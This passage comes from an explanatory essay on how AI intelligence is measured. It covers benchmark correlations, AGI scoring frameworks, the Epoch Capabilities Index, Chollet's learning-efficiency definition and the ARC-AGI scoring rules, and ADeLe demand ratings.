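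Size and ability are also compatible explanations. If researchers tested children aged 5 to 15, scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and memory would correlate strongly because older children really are better at all three. But researchers would learn little from the correlation about whether these abilities go together in children of the same age, which is what psychologists want to know when they study g. The equivalent for AI would be to test a large group of models with similar sizes and training budgets. Krakauer's newest group, from September 2024 onwards, comes closer to this, and the dominant dimension accounted for only 64% of the variation in it. However, the group has just four models, too few to show that the general factor is weakening.

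A group of models can also show a strong general factor when each model's abilities are very uneven by human standards. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 100 on knowledge and 0, 10 and 20 on memory. The scores correlate perfectly, because every 20-point rise in knowledge comes with a 10-point rise in memory. Yet all three models are far worse at memory than at knowledge. Factor analysis is based on differences between test-takers, so it misses a weakness they all share.

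### Whether different benchmarks measure different things

If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen were for capabilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and summarisation, and 39 were for safety, such as bias and refusing harmful requests.

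The researchers labeled each benchmark with the concept it was supposed to measure, using its makers' description where possible. They excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, they calculated the correlation between the two rankings of models. They then compared the correlations for pairs measuring the same concept with those for pairs measuring different concepts.

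They also looked at individual answers. For a pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the models' results and tried to predict them by giving each model either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, the predictions should be more accurate with separate abilities.

There were four main findings:

- **Safety benchmarks with the same label often disagreed.** Two benchmarks for bias, for example, could rank the models quite differently.
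- **Capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as much as those with the same label.** Using separate abilities for knowledge and reasoning improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Using separate abilities for two reasoning benchmarks improved them by 0.016. Summarisation was the one capability that stood apart.
- **The design of a benchmark sometimes mattered more than its subject.** In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, having the same scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as having the same concept.
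- **Some benchmarks seemed to measure something other than what their makers intended.** Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

The BBQ result makes sense given the test items. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" might be biased, or it might just be reasoning badly.

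The finding about knowledge and reasoning is harder to interpret. Perhaps the benchmarks fail to isolate the abilities they are named after, as when a reasoning question also requires a lot of knowledge. Or perhaps the abilities are distinct, but the models differ so much in overall quality that the distinction hardly shows. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, so their results don't show which explanation is right. However, the method can detect a large difference. Treating refusing harmful requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062, because models that were good at one tended to be bad at the other.

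Epoch AI found a slightly clearer separation between categories among 17 benchmarks. The median correlation between rankings was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. Either way, high scores on ten benchmarks are much weaker evidence that a model is general than ten independent results would be.

### A total out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". It starts from human psychology instead of existing benchmarks, dividing cognition into ten domains based on CHC theory, each worth up to 10 points.

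| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The models score zero on memory storage because they can't keep learning from new experiences. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. They give little credit for workarounds, such as putting a long history into the prompt or letting a model search documents, because they think these hide the weakness without fixing it.

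The framework describes tasks instead of supplying a fixed set of questions, so testers can use whatever tests are best at the time. This makes the score harder for developers to game but leaves more to the graders' judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people may reach different totals.

A well-educated adult might not score 100%. The sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture. Many graduates could not answer all three. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every dimension tested, not someone with a typical college degree. So GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it had 57% of an ordinary graduate's ability.

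Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to adding up the domains, because a sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Fourati uses a family of averages that can be made stricter:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p controls how far a high score can compensate for a low one. When p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches zero, the formula becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the scores. The two systems from the start of this section then get very different overall scores.

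| | Ordinary average (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full marks in six domains, zero in four | 60% | 36% | 0% |
| 60% in all ten domains | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%.

The stricter formula also requires arbitrary choices. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero however good the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Counting the zero as 1% instead would give about 39%. Fourati also points out that 24% is closer than the original total to GPT-5's scores of 10 to 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support, because there is no reason percentages on such different tests should match.

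Hendrycks and colleagues largely accept the underlying criticism. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be badly impaired if it had no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

### A profile against the human distribution

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework does not include a total score. It was developed by Burnell, who also led the 2023 factor analysis, and colleagues, and it lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

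The proposed evaluation has three stages. Testers first give the AI system a wide range of tasks for each of ten faculties, using private test items and having an independent party check the results. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty and publish the ten percentages as a profile.

The human sample would be a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Burnell and colleagues want to cover a wide range of human ability, but they also think real-world tasks often need knowledge people gain through schooling. The sample would provide the robust comparison with people that they think earlier frameworks, including *A Definition of AGI*, lack. It would probably also set a higher standard than a sample of all adults.

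One of their milestones is a system that scores above the human median in all ten faculties. Few people would reach it, though it may sound like a description of an average person. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, about the usual figure for human mental tests, only one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024. A system could therefore fall short of this milestone and still have a more even profile than most people.

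The two frameworks could also give different results for the same system. Burnell and colleagues look at what a system can do, regardless of how, and want to test it with its built-in tools. An assistant that saved notes and reliably consulted them weeks later might do well on their memory tasks, but Hendrycks and colleagues might regard the notes as another workaround.

Burnell and colleagues illustrated their method with profiles of hypothetical systems. They considered existing benchmarks inadequate, especially for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In March 2026 Google therefore launched a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of these four faculties and of executive functions. The results were due on 1 June, according to Burnell and Kelly's announcement.

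Separate scores are useful only if they measure separate things. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that separate things will be difficult to measure, since even knowledge and reasoning benchmarks ranked models in much the same way. But a profile could be useful even if the rankings are similar, because it would show a weakness that every model shares compared with people, as in the example of knowledge and memory.

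### Ranking models against each other

Another option is to compare models with one another instead of with people. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this by combining scores from 41 benchmarks on one scale, according to Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. The calculation estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty together, assuming that scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability increases.

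This can link models that never took the same test. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy benchmark and model B scores 80%. On a hard benchmark, B scores 30% and model C scores 60%. If the two curves are equally steep, the differences in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), put B 1.39 units above A and C 1.25 units above B. C is therefore 2.64 units above A and should score about 93% on the easy benchmark, which it never took.

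This lets Epoch compare models from different years, even after the benchmarks used for the older models have become too easy to be useful. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also uses the scale to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations. But the calculation relies on the benchmarks measuring roughly the same thing. If B were unusually good at the kind of task in the hard benchmark, C's lead over B would shrink, and C would look worse than it is.

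Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one dimension doesn't capture all the differences in models' benchmark scores. It describes what remains after removing the dominant dimension, and jokingly names the remainder after Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same index score can therefore have different strengths.

The numbers on the scale are also hard to interpret. In *General capability*, an August 2026 essay, Gregory Lewis compares the index to IQ. Going from an IQ of 85 to 100 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130, because the scoring method determines the size of the steps. Similarly, a ten-point rise in the index may not be the same improvement at the bottom of the scale as at the top. Epoch also says that an index value is abstract on its own, and publishes curves that convert it into expected scores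 on particular benchmarks.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues that benchmarks are more useful for ranking models than for measuring them in absolute terms. The new versions of ImageNet described earlier support this, since models' accuracy changed but their order hardly did. The scores in *A Definition of AGI* are another example. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so changing the weights of the domains could change both totals considerably but could not put GPT-4 ahead.

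Rankings of models are less reliable when each model is better at some tasks, as with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, whose order depended on the test. They also can't show whether the best model is better or worse than a person. That matters little to a company choosing between two models, but someone who wants to know whether machines have reached human-level intelligence needs that comparison.

### Value choices in a single number

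Anyone who produces a single score for intelligence has to decide which abilities to include, how much each counts and whether strengths can make up for weaknesses. Critics of IQ tests have long objected that these decisions reflect what the testers value. As Krakauer recounts, some argued that a single score hides distinct abilities, while the psychologist Robert Sternberg thought it favoured analytical reasoning over creative and practical thinking.

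The same disagreement arises over AI, even among people who start from the same theory. One version of CHC theory has 16 broad abilities, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, including touch and smell. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC theory but gives sensorimotor ability half of the total weight, citing evidence that the body is central to human thought. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to move would get 50% by this formula but could get 100% by the one Hendrycks and colleagues use.

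One reply is that the choices make little difference in practice. Krakauer cites research in which general factors from independently designed sets of human tests correlated above 0.95 with one another. Someone who scored highly on one set would almost certainly have scored highly on the others, whatever their designers valued. General factor scores also predict job performance and educational attainment, so they are useful even to people who dislike the name "intelligence".

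This is a good reply for people, because their abilities tend to rise and fall together. It may also work for comparisons between models, which often show an even stronger general factor. But it doesn't work for comparisons between models and people, whose strengths can be very different. A person who scored 60% in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains would rank just above GPT-5, which averages 57%. If memory storage were left out, GPT-5's average would be 63%, and it would rank just above the person. The order here depends only on how the domains are weighted, just as it can depend on the mix of tasks in a benchmark.

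Publishing a profile avoids only some of these choices, because someone still has to choose the faculties and combine several tasks into a score for each. An employer or regulator making a decision will also need to weigh the scores against one another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* therefore asks testers to disclose how they adapted human tests, what weights they used and how they set the threshold for AGI. Publishing the separate domain scores too lets an employer who cares a great deal about memory give it more weight. If memory storage counted for 30% of the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%.

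## Measuring how efficiently a system learns

A profile of separate abilities shows what a system can do, but not how much help it needed to learn it. One system may have learned a game from a few rounds of play and another from millions. Chollet argued in 2019 that a measure of intelligence should capture this difference.

### How developers can buy skill

Chollet says developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or extra training data, without making a system any better at learning. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. If its developers can generate unlimited data, it can play any video game well, but it can't handle anything that differs much from what it has stored.

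He saw a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. A strong human player can play well with a new character on the first try. When OpenAI let the public play against the system, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

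Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows, how much experience it has had and how new the tasks are. He doesn't present this as the only valid definition. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but finds it hard to deny that it is a sign of intelligence.

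### The formal definition

Chollet's formula uses algorithmic complexity. The algorithmic complexity H of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. H(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input.

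Let S be the shortest program that does a task well enough. Chollet compares S with what the system has to work with:

| Term | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge, P | [H(S) − H(S given the starting system)] / H(S) | The share of the solution that the system has at the start |
| Experience, E | Sum over all training steps of [H(S given the system) − H(S given the system and the new data)], divided by H(S) | The relevant information that training offers and the system has not yet absorbed |
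| Generalisation difficulty, GD | H(S given the starting system and the shortest program that is perfect in training) / H(S) | The share of the solution that training doesn't supply |

Only relevant prior knowledge counts, so knowing French has almost no effect on a system's measured efficiency in a test of chess. Repeating a lesson adds to a system's experience only until the system has absorbed it, so a slow learner that needs the same lesson ten times gains more experience from those repetitions than a fast learner does.

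Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with labelled points on a line. In training, the point at −0.75 is "false" and the point at 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if above zero" is short and fits both. But the next point, at −0.1, is "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Generalising is hard here because the simplest program that works in training doesn't do well enough on new points.

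The full definition is

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, ω is the value the tester places on reaching it, and p(C) is the probability of a particular course of training, C. The sum covers only the courses that bring the system to θ, so a system that sometimes fails to learn gets a lower score. The tasks in the average make up the scope. Chollet thinks researchers should use tasks that matter to people, since that is the only scope they can currently assess.

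Suppose that three systems reach the same skill at one task.

| | Fast learner | Slow learner | System trained on similar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Experience | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Generalisation difficulty | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| GD / (P + E) | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.11 |

The third system loses twice. It started with more of the solution, and because of that the task was less new to it.

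Nobody can calculate prior knowledge, experience or generalisation difficulty exactly for a real system, because that requires knowing which program is the shortest. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, but some programs run forever and no general method can identify them all. Researchers can look for approximations instead. Scope and value don't have this problem, but they depend on the tester's choices.

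Chollet accepts that fully measuring prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar prior knowledge, on the same tasks and at the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience.

### From puzzles to games

ARC-AGI-1 was Chollet's first attempt at such a test. It had 1,000 grid puzzles, each with its own rule, so practising on some should not reveal the rules of others. Every test-taker saw the same examples, about three per puzzle, which kept experience equal. To keep prior knowledge equal, the puzzles relied only on "Core Knowledge", which psychologists think people have from birth or early childhood. It includes object persistence, the idea that agents pursue goals, small numbers, and basic geometry.

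But the score was the share of puzzles solved, so it didn't measure how much experience a test-taker needed. Chollet also acknowledged he had not measured the generalisation difficulty of the puzzles or shown that scores predicted anything outside the test. He suggested a better version in which test-takers could ask for more examples and would be scored on how much feedback they needed.

In 2025, ARC-AGI-2 kept the format but made the rules more complex, so a puzzle took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. ARC-AGI-3 came closer to Chollet's suggestion, because players learn by acting and the score depends on how many actions they need. Its designers used a rough version of algorithmic complexity to check that the games were new. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

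| Benchmark | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2020 | Winner of the first competition | About 20% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | 2024 | Best entry in ARC Prize 2024 | 53.5% |
| | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2025 | Winner of ARC Prize 2025 | 24% |
| | Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 31%, or 54% with added software |
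| | December 2026 | Winner of ARC Prize 2026 | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with its developer's memory features |
| | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, or 100% with its developer's memory features |
| | December 2026 | Winner of the open competition | 72.56% |

Language-model scores on ARC-AGI-1, which Willison (2024) quoted from a post by Chollet, barely rose for four years, while developers made models much larger and better at most other things. The scores then jumped with o3, which reasons at length before answering. Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model could. This history supports the claim that the test measured something other than accumulated skill.

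*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding software that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly refine its answers raised the cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle from $0.81 to $31. A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the competition's grand prize with a score of 91.25% (Faisal and EconoTimes, *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026).

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on efficiency as well as success, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ones. In May 2026 the leading models were still below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. Sol scored 7.8% in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "scandalous". Astra came out less than two months later.

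### How ARC-AGI-3 calculates its score

If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the AI system takes, then

level score = the smaller of 1.15 and (h / a)²

A level that the system doesn't finish scores zero. The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the paper's text gives a maximum of 115%. The ARC Prize Foundation's current documentation also gives 115%, and Banwait (2026) writes the formula the same way in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*.

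The score for each game is a weighted average of its level scores, where level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 has 2, and so on. Early levels have less weight because they are tutorials that a player can sometimes finish by luck. In one game, random moves complete the first level once in 355 tries. The total score is the average over all games.

Suppose a system completes a five-level game, matching the human baseline on the first two levels and using twice as many actions on the last three.

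| Level | Weight | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 25% | 1.25 |
| Total | 15 | | 6.00 |

Its game score is 6/15, or 40%. Without squaring the ratio, the last three levels would earn 50% each, and the game score would be 60%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it thinks a system that needs twice as many actions as people should get less than half the credit.

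A second limit stops a system from making up for levels it never finishes. If it completes only the first four of five levels, it can earn at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficiently it plays them.

The baseline was originally the number of actions taken by the second-best of ten players. But in at least one level this depended partly on luck, because an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest route. On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize switched to the median player among those who finished the level (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). If five people finish in 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 actions, the baseline moves from 50 to 60, and the score of a system that takes 60 actions rises from 69% to 100%. At the time, the changes shifted overall scores by only about half a percentage point.

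ARC Prize raised the maximum for a level from 100% to 115% on the same day. Previously, a player who beat the baseline easily on every level but one could not get 100% for the game. The change fixed this, but it also means that ARC Prize isn't quite right to say that a system with 100% has matched the median player on every level. In a five-level game, a system that earns 115% on the first four levels can take 19% more actions than the baseline on the last and still get 100%.

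The limit also hides how far a system is ahead of people, as momom2 objected. ARC Prize reports that Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline, but a system needs to use only about 7% fewer to earn the maximum score. The limit was meant to stop one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score, which is a reasonable aim, but the raw action counts are now more informative than the scores.

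### Computation is free

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for hours or simulate thousands of moves without losing credit. The method in *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) relies heavily on this. Its harness has a model write a program that imitates the game, check the program against every move so far, and search within it for a plan. If the game then does something the program didn't predict, the harness cancels the rest of the plan.

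With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% in Anthropic's own coding tool. In another test, Claude Opus 4.8 played a level of the game LS20 with and without the search feature. Without it, the model had a program that correctly reproduced all 252 earlier moves, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions. With search, it took 65. If neither run reached the maximum score, squaring would make this a 13-fold difference in score. The model apparently had a good account of the rules in both runs, so the score measures planning as well as learning.

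*ARC-AGI-3* uses the number of actions as a stand-in for several resources, including data, time, computation and risk. This works well for data and risk, because each action reveals something about the game and could lose it. It works poorly for computation, which a player can use without acting. However, ARC Prize publishes costs separately, and its *Leaderboard* plots them against scores. Chollet said in 2019 that researchers could add computing, time or energy to his definition of intelligence if they cared about those.

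People would do much better on a measure that included energy. ARC Prize estimates that powering a brain for a 90-minute session of about nine games would cost 0.6 cents in electricity. Astra's best run cost $18,817. That price covers much more than electricity, but this can't explain such a large difference.

### Human knowledge and the knowledge models have

The games assume that the player has human Core Knowledge, which could put a machine at a disadvantage. Banwait tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of LS20. The model used 200 to 300 actions without finishing when it received the screen as numbers, but finished in 12 to 24 when it received a picture. This was one trial of one level, but it suggests that the model's main difficulty was seeing the objects rather than working out what to do with them.

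Chollet accepts that a system without this knowledge is at a disadvantage. He thinks a test of human-like intelligence has to assume some knowledge, and that its makers should say exactly what. He also admits that ARC might not correctly capture what people know from birth, because psychologists still disagree about it. Newer models seem to have overcome the disadvantage, since Astra got almost everything right working from numbers.

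Extra knowledge is now a bigger problem than missing knowledge. Chollet's 2019 paper says nobody should use a test like this to compare systems that have more prior knowledge than the test assumes. Language models are trained on text about an enormous number of games. ARC Prize tries to make this knowledge useless by avoiding letters, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". This is a sensible precaution against general knowledge, but it doesn't help if developers have trained a model on games made to resemble the test.

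### Training in place of learning

In the example of three systems, the fast learner and the system trained on similar tasks had the same amount of experience during the test. If they used the same number of actions, ARC-AGI-3 would give them the same score, even though Chollet's formula gives one of them seven times the intelligence of the other. The benchmark doesn't measure prior knowledge or generalisation difficulty, so it depends on the games being new to everyone.

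ARC Prize believes that training on similar puzzles undermined the first two benchmarks, partly because Gemini 3 was familiar with their colour code. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this could produce millions of puzzles, enough that little in the test would be new to the model.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize kept 110 of the 135 games private and gave them different mechanics from the public ones. It never puts scores from public games on its official leaderboard, and it tries to exclude systems prepared specially for the benchmark. These measures make direct copying much harder. But ARC Prize can't inspect a company's training data, so it can't rule out that the company trained its system on thousands of invented games.

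In February 2026, Chollet predicted that models would master the benchmark in about a year, and that scores would "go up fast" if the big companies targeted it, according to posts quoted in a Hacker News thread with intenex. Models mastered it only about five months after launch. Either faster general progress or targeting would explain the speed.

Results on other new games can help separate these explanations. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, uses text games with hidden rules. In one, the player asks whether strings of symbols fit a secret rule, then classifies new strings and loses a life for each mistake. Zeng and colleagues found that Astra won 19 of the 21 public games at maximum effort without their harness, and all 21 with it. Practice on coloured grids would not directly prepare a model for these games, so these results make it unlikely that Astra had only learned to play ARC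 games, though it may still have practised finding hidden rules.

### What near-perfect scores show

High scores are good evidence that the best models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game from little experience. They are weaker evidence of general intelligence, because some very narrow systems have also done well on ARC. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that is trained only on the puzzle it is solving, starting from scratch each time. It solved 20% of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while GPT-4o solved 5% in the official test. By Chollet's definition, CompressARC learns efficiently, since it starts with little knowledge and sees only a few examples. But its score doesn't show that it can't do anything except ARC puzzles.

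In 2019, Chollet hoped that a system with human-level scores on ARC could learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and warned that it could prove wrong, as had earlier hopes that chess programs would lead to broader abilities. The evidence since then is mixed. Astra scored far above GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 but slightly below it on the adapted version of GDPval, which tests office work. One pair of models is too little evidence to draw a conclusion, but a test of general learning ability should usually predict which model does better on other tasks.

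Faisal reports that ARC Prize linked the exploration, planning and memory that ARC-AGI-3 requires to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. The comparison is plausible, but it is based on a description of the abilities involved, and nobody has shown that ARC scores predict success in research.

In its September post, which Chollet reviewed before publication, ARC Prize says that Astra "represents meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that it is AGI. This fits the series' stated purpose of measuring the remaining gap between AI and people's ability to learn any skill. On that reading, a low score reveals a gap, and a high score shows only that this particular gap has closed. This position is consistent, and ARC Prize took it before the scores rose, but it also means that no ARC benchmark could ever show that a machine has general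 intelligence.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise calls the result impressive but not proof of AGI, and says the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects models to do best where they can check their answers and to struggle with open-ended tasks. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that prediction, because players always find out when they have completed a level. ARC-AGI-4 may come closer to testing it. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release that benchmark in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

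## Defining difficulty by the task instead of by who solves it

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns, but people still set its standard. Some researchers try to avoid this by judging a task's difficulty by what it requires. They may describe those requirements in ordinary language and rate each question against the descriptions, or leave people out entirely and define intelligence through the length of computer programs.

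### Rating what a question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in April 2026, introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a method that rates every question on 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The remaining two, volume and atypicality, cover factors that make a question harder without calling for more ability. Volume is the amount of work. Ten easy sums are harder to get completely right than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. Atypicality is how unusual the question is, which matters because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one.

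The levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A written guide describes each level and gives three example questions. GPT-4o used these guides to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Human raters needed 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on a single scale, so rating all the questions on every scale would have taken them roughly 3,000 to 6,000 hours.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 questions, each on one scale, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. But the ratings sometimes differed widely. For a question about the results of fertilisation, the researchers rated the demand for applied science at 0 and GPT-4o rated it at 4.

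### One question, step by step

The supplement to the *Nature* paper by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) includes a question in which a girl called Miranda enlarges a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long, keeping its proportions. The new picture is 10 cm wide, and the test-taker has to choose its length from ten options.

The question's highest demand is for knowledge of the formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic. Both GPT-4o and the researchers rated this demand at level 2. ADeLe also records how hard an answer is to guess. With ten options, a random guess fails 90% of the time.

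Testers then find the level of each demand that a system can handle. To measure knowledge of the formal sciences, for example, they take the questions on which no other demand is higher than this one and calculate how often the system succeeds at each level. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The system's ability is the level at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Repeating this for all 18 scales produces its ability profile.

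Finally, testers compare the system's ability profile with the question's demands. A system with an ability of 4 on every scale should usually solve Miranda's problem, because every demand is at least two levels below its ability. GPT-4o did solve it. It failed a question that both GPT-4o and the researchers had rated at level 5 for quantitative reasoning, about whether a certain kind of polynomial can identify the numbers that are not perfect squares.

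A single weakness can cause a system to fail. Suppose a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question has demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average ability is well above the average demand, but it will probably fail because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the system has only level 2.

### What the profiles explain

An ability level should depend much less on the mix of questions than an average score does. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta, which got 62% of 3,785 natural science questions right. Its ability, estimated from the curve, was 4.3. If a test-maker added 500 copies of each of the hardest questions, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

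An ADeLe profile also doesn't depend on which other models the researchers tested. The results of factor analysis do, which may partly explain why one group found three factors among language models and another found a single general factor.

The ratings can also explain results that seem contradictory, such as a small DeepSeek reasoning model getting very different scores on four benchmarks that all supposedly test reasoning.

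| Benchmark | Score | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Level 2 or lower on the reasoning scales for a typical question |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, but otherwise similar |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at about level 4, and sometimes 5 |

The model's abilities on the three main reasoning scales were between 4.2 and 4.5. Its high score on GSM8K and low score on OlymMATH Hard both fit a model that can reason up to about level 4, but either score alone might mislead a reader about whether it can reason. A lack of knowledge, rather than of reasoning ability, lowered its score on GPQA.

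Zhou and colleagues used the same ratings to check whether benchmarks measure what their makers say they measure. They required a benchmark to have a wide range of levels for the intended abilities and low levels for everything else. None of the 20 met both conditions. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but the only demand that varied enough was attention, the ability to find the relevant details in a long text.

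### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would answer correctly. They trained a simple prediction program for each of 15 language models, using the 18 ratings and the guessing figure. They measured each program's accuracy with the AUROC, which is the probability that the program rates a question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one the model got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1.

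| Questions to predict | AUROC | Typical error in the predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| New tasks | 0.81 | 2 percentage points |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 percentage points |

The researchers trained a language model on the full text of the questions. It did as well as the simple program on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and lower still on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something general about the questions, and not only features of particular benchmarks. The language model also needed about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model whose answers it predicted, while the simple program needed four seconds on a laptop processor.

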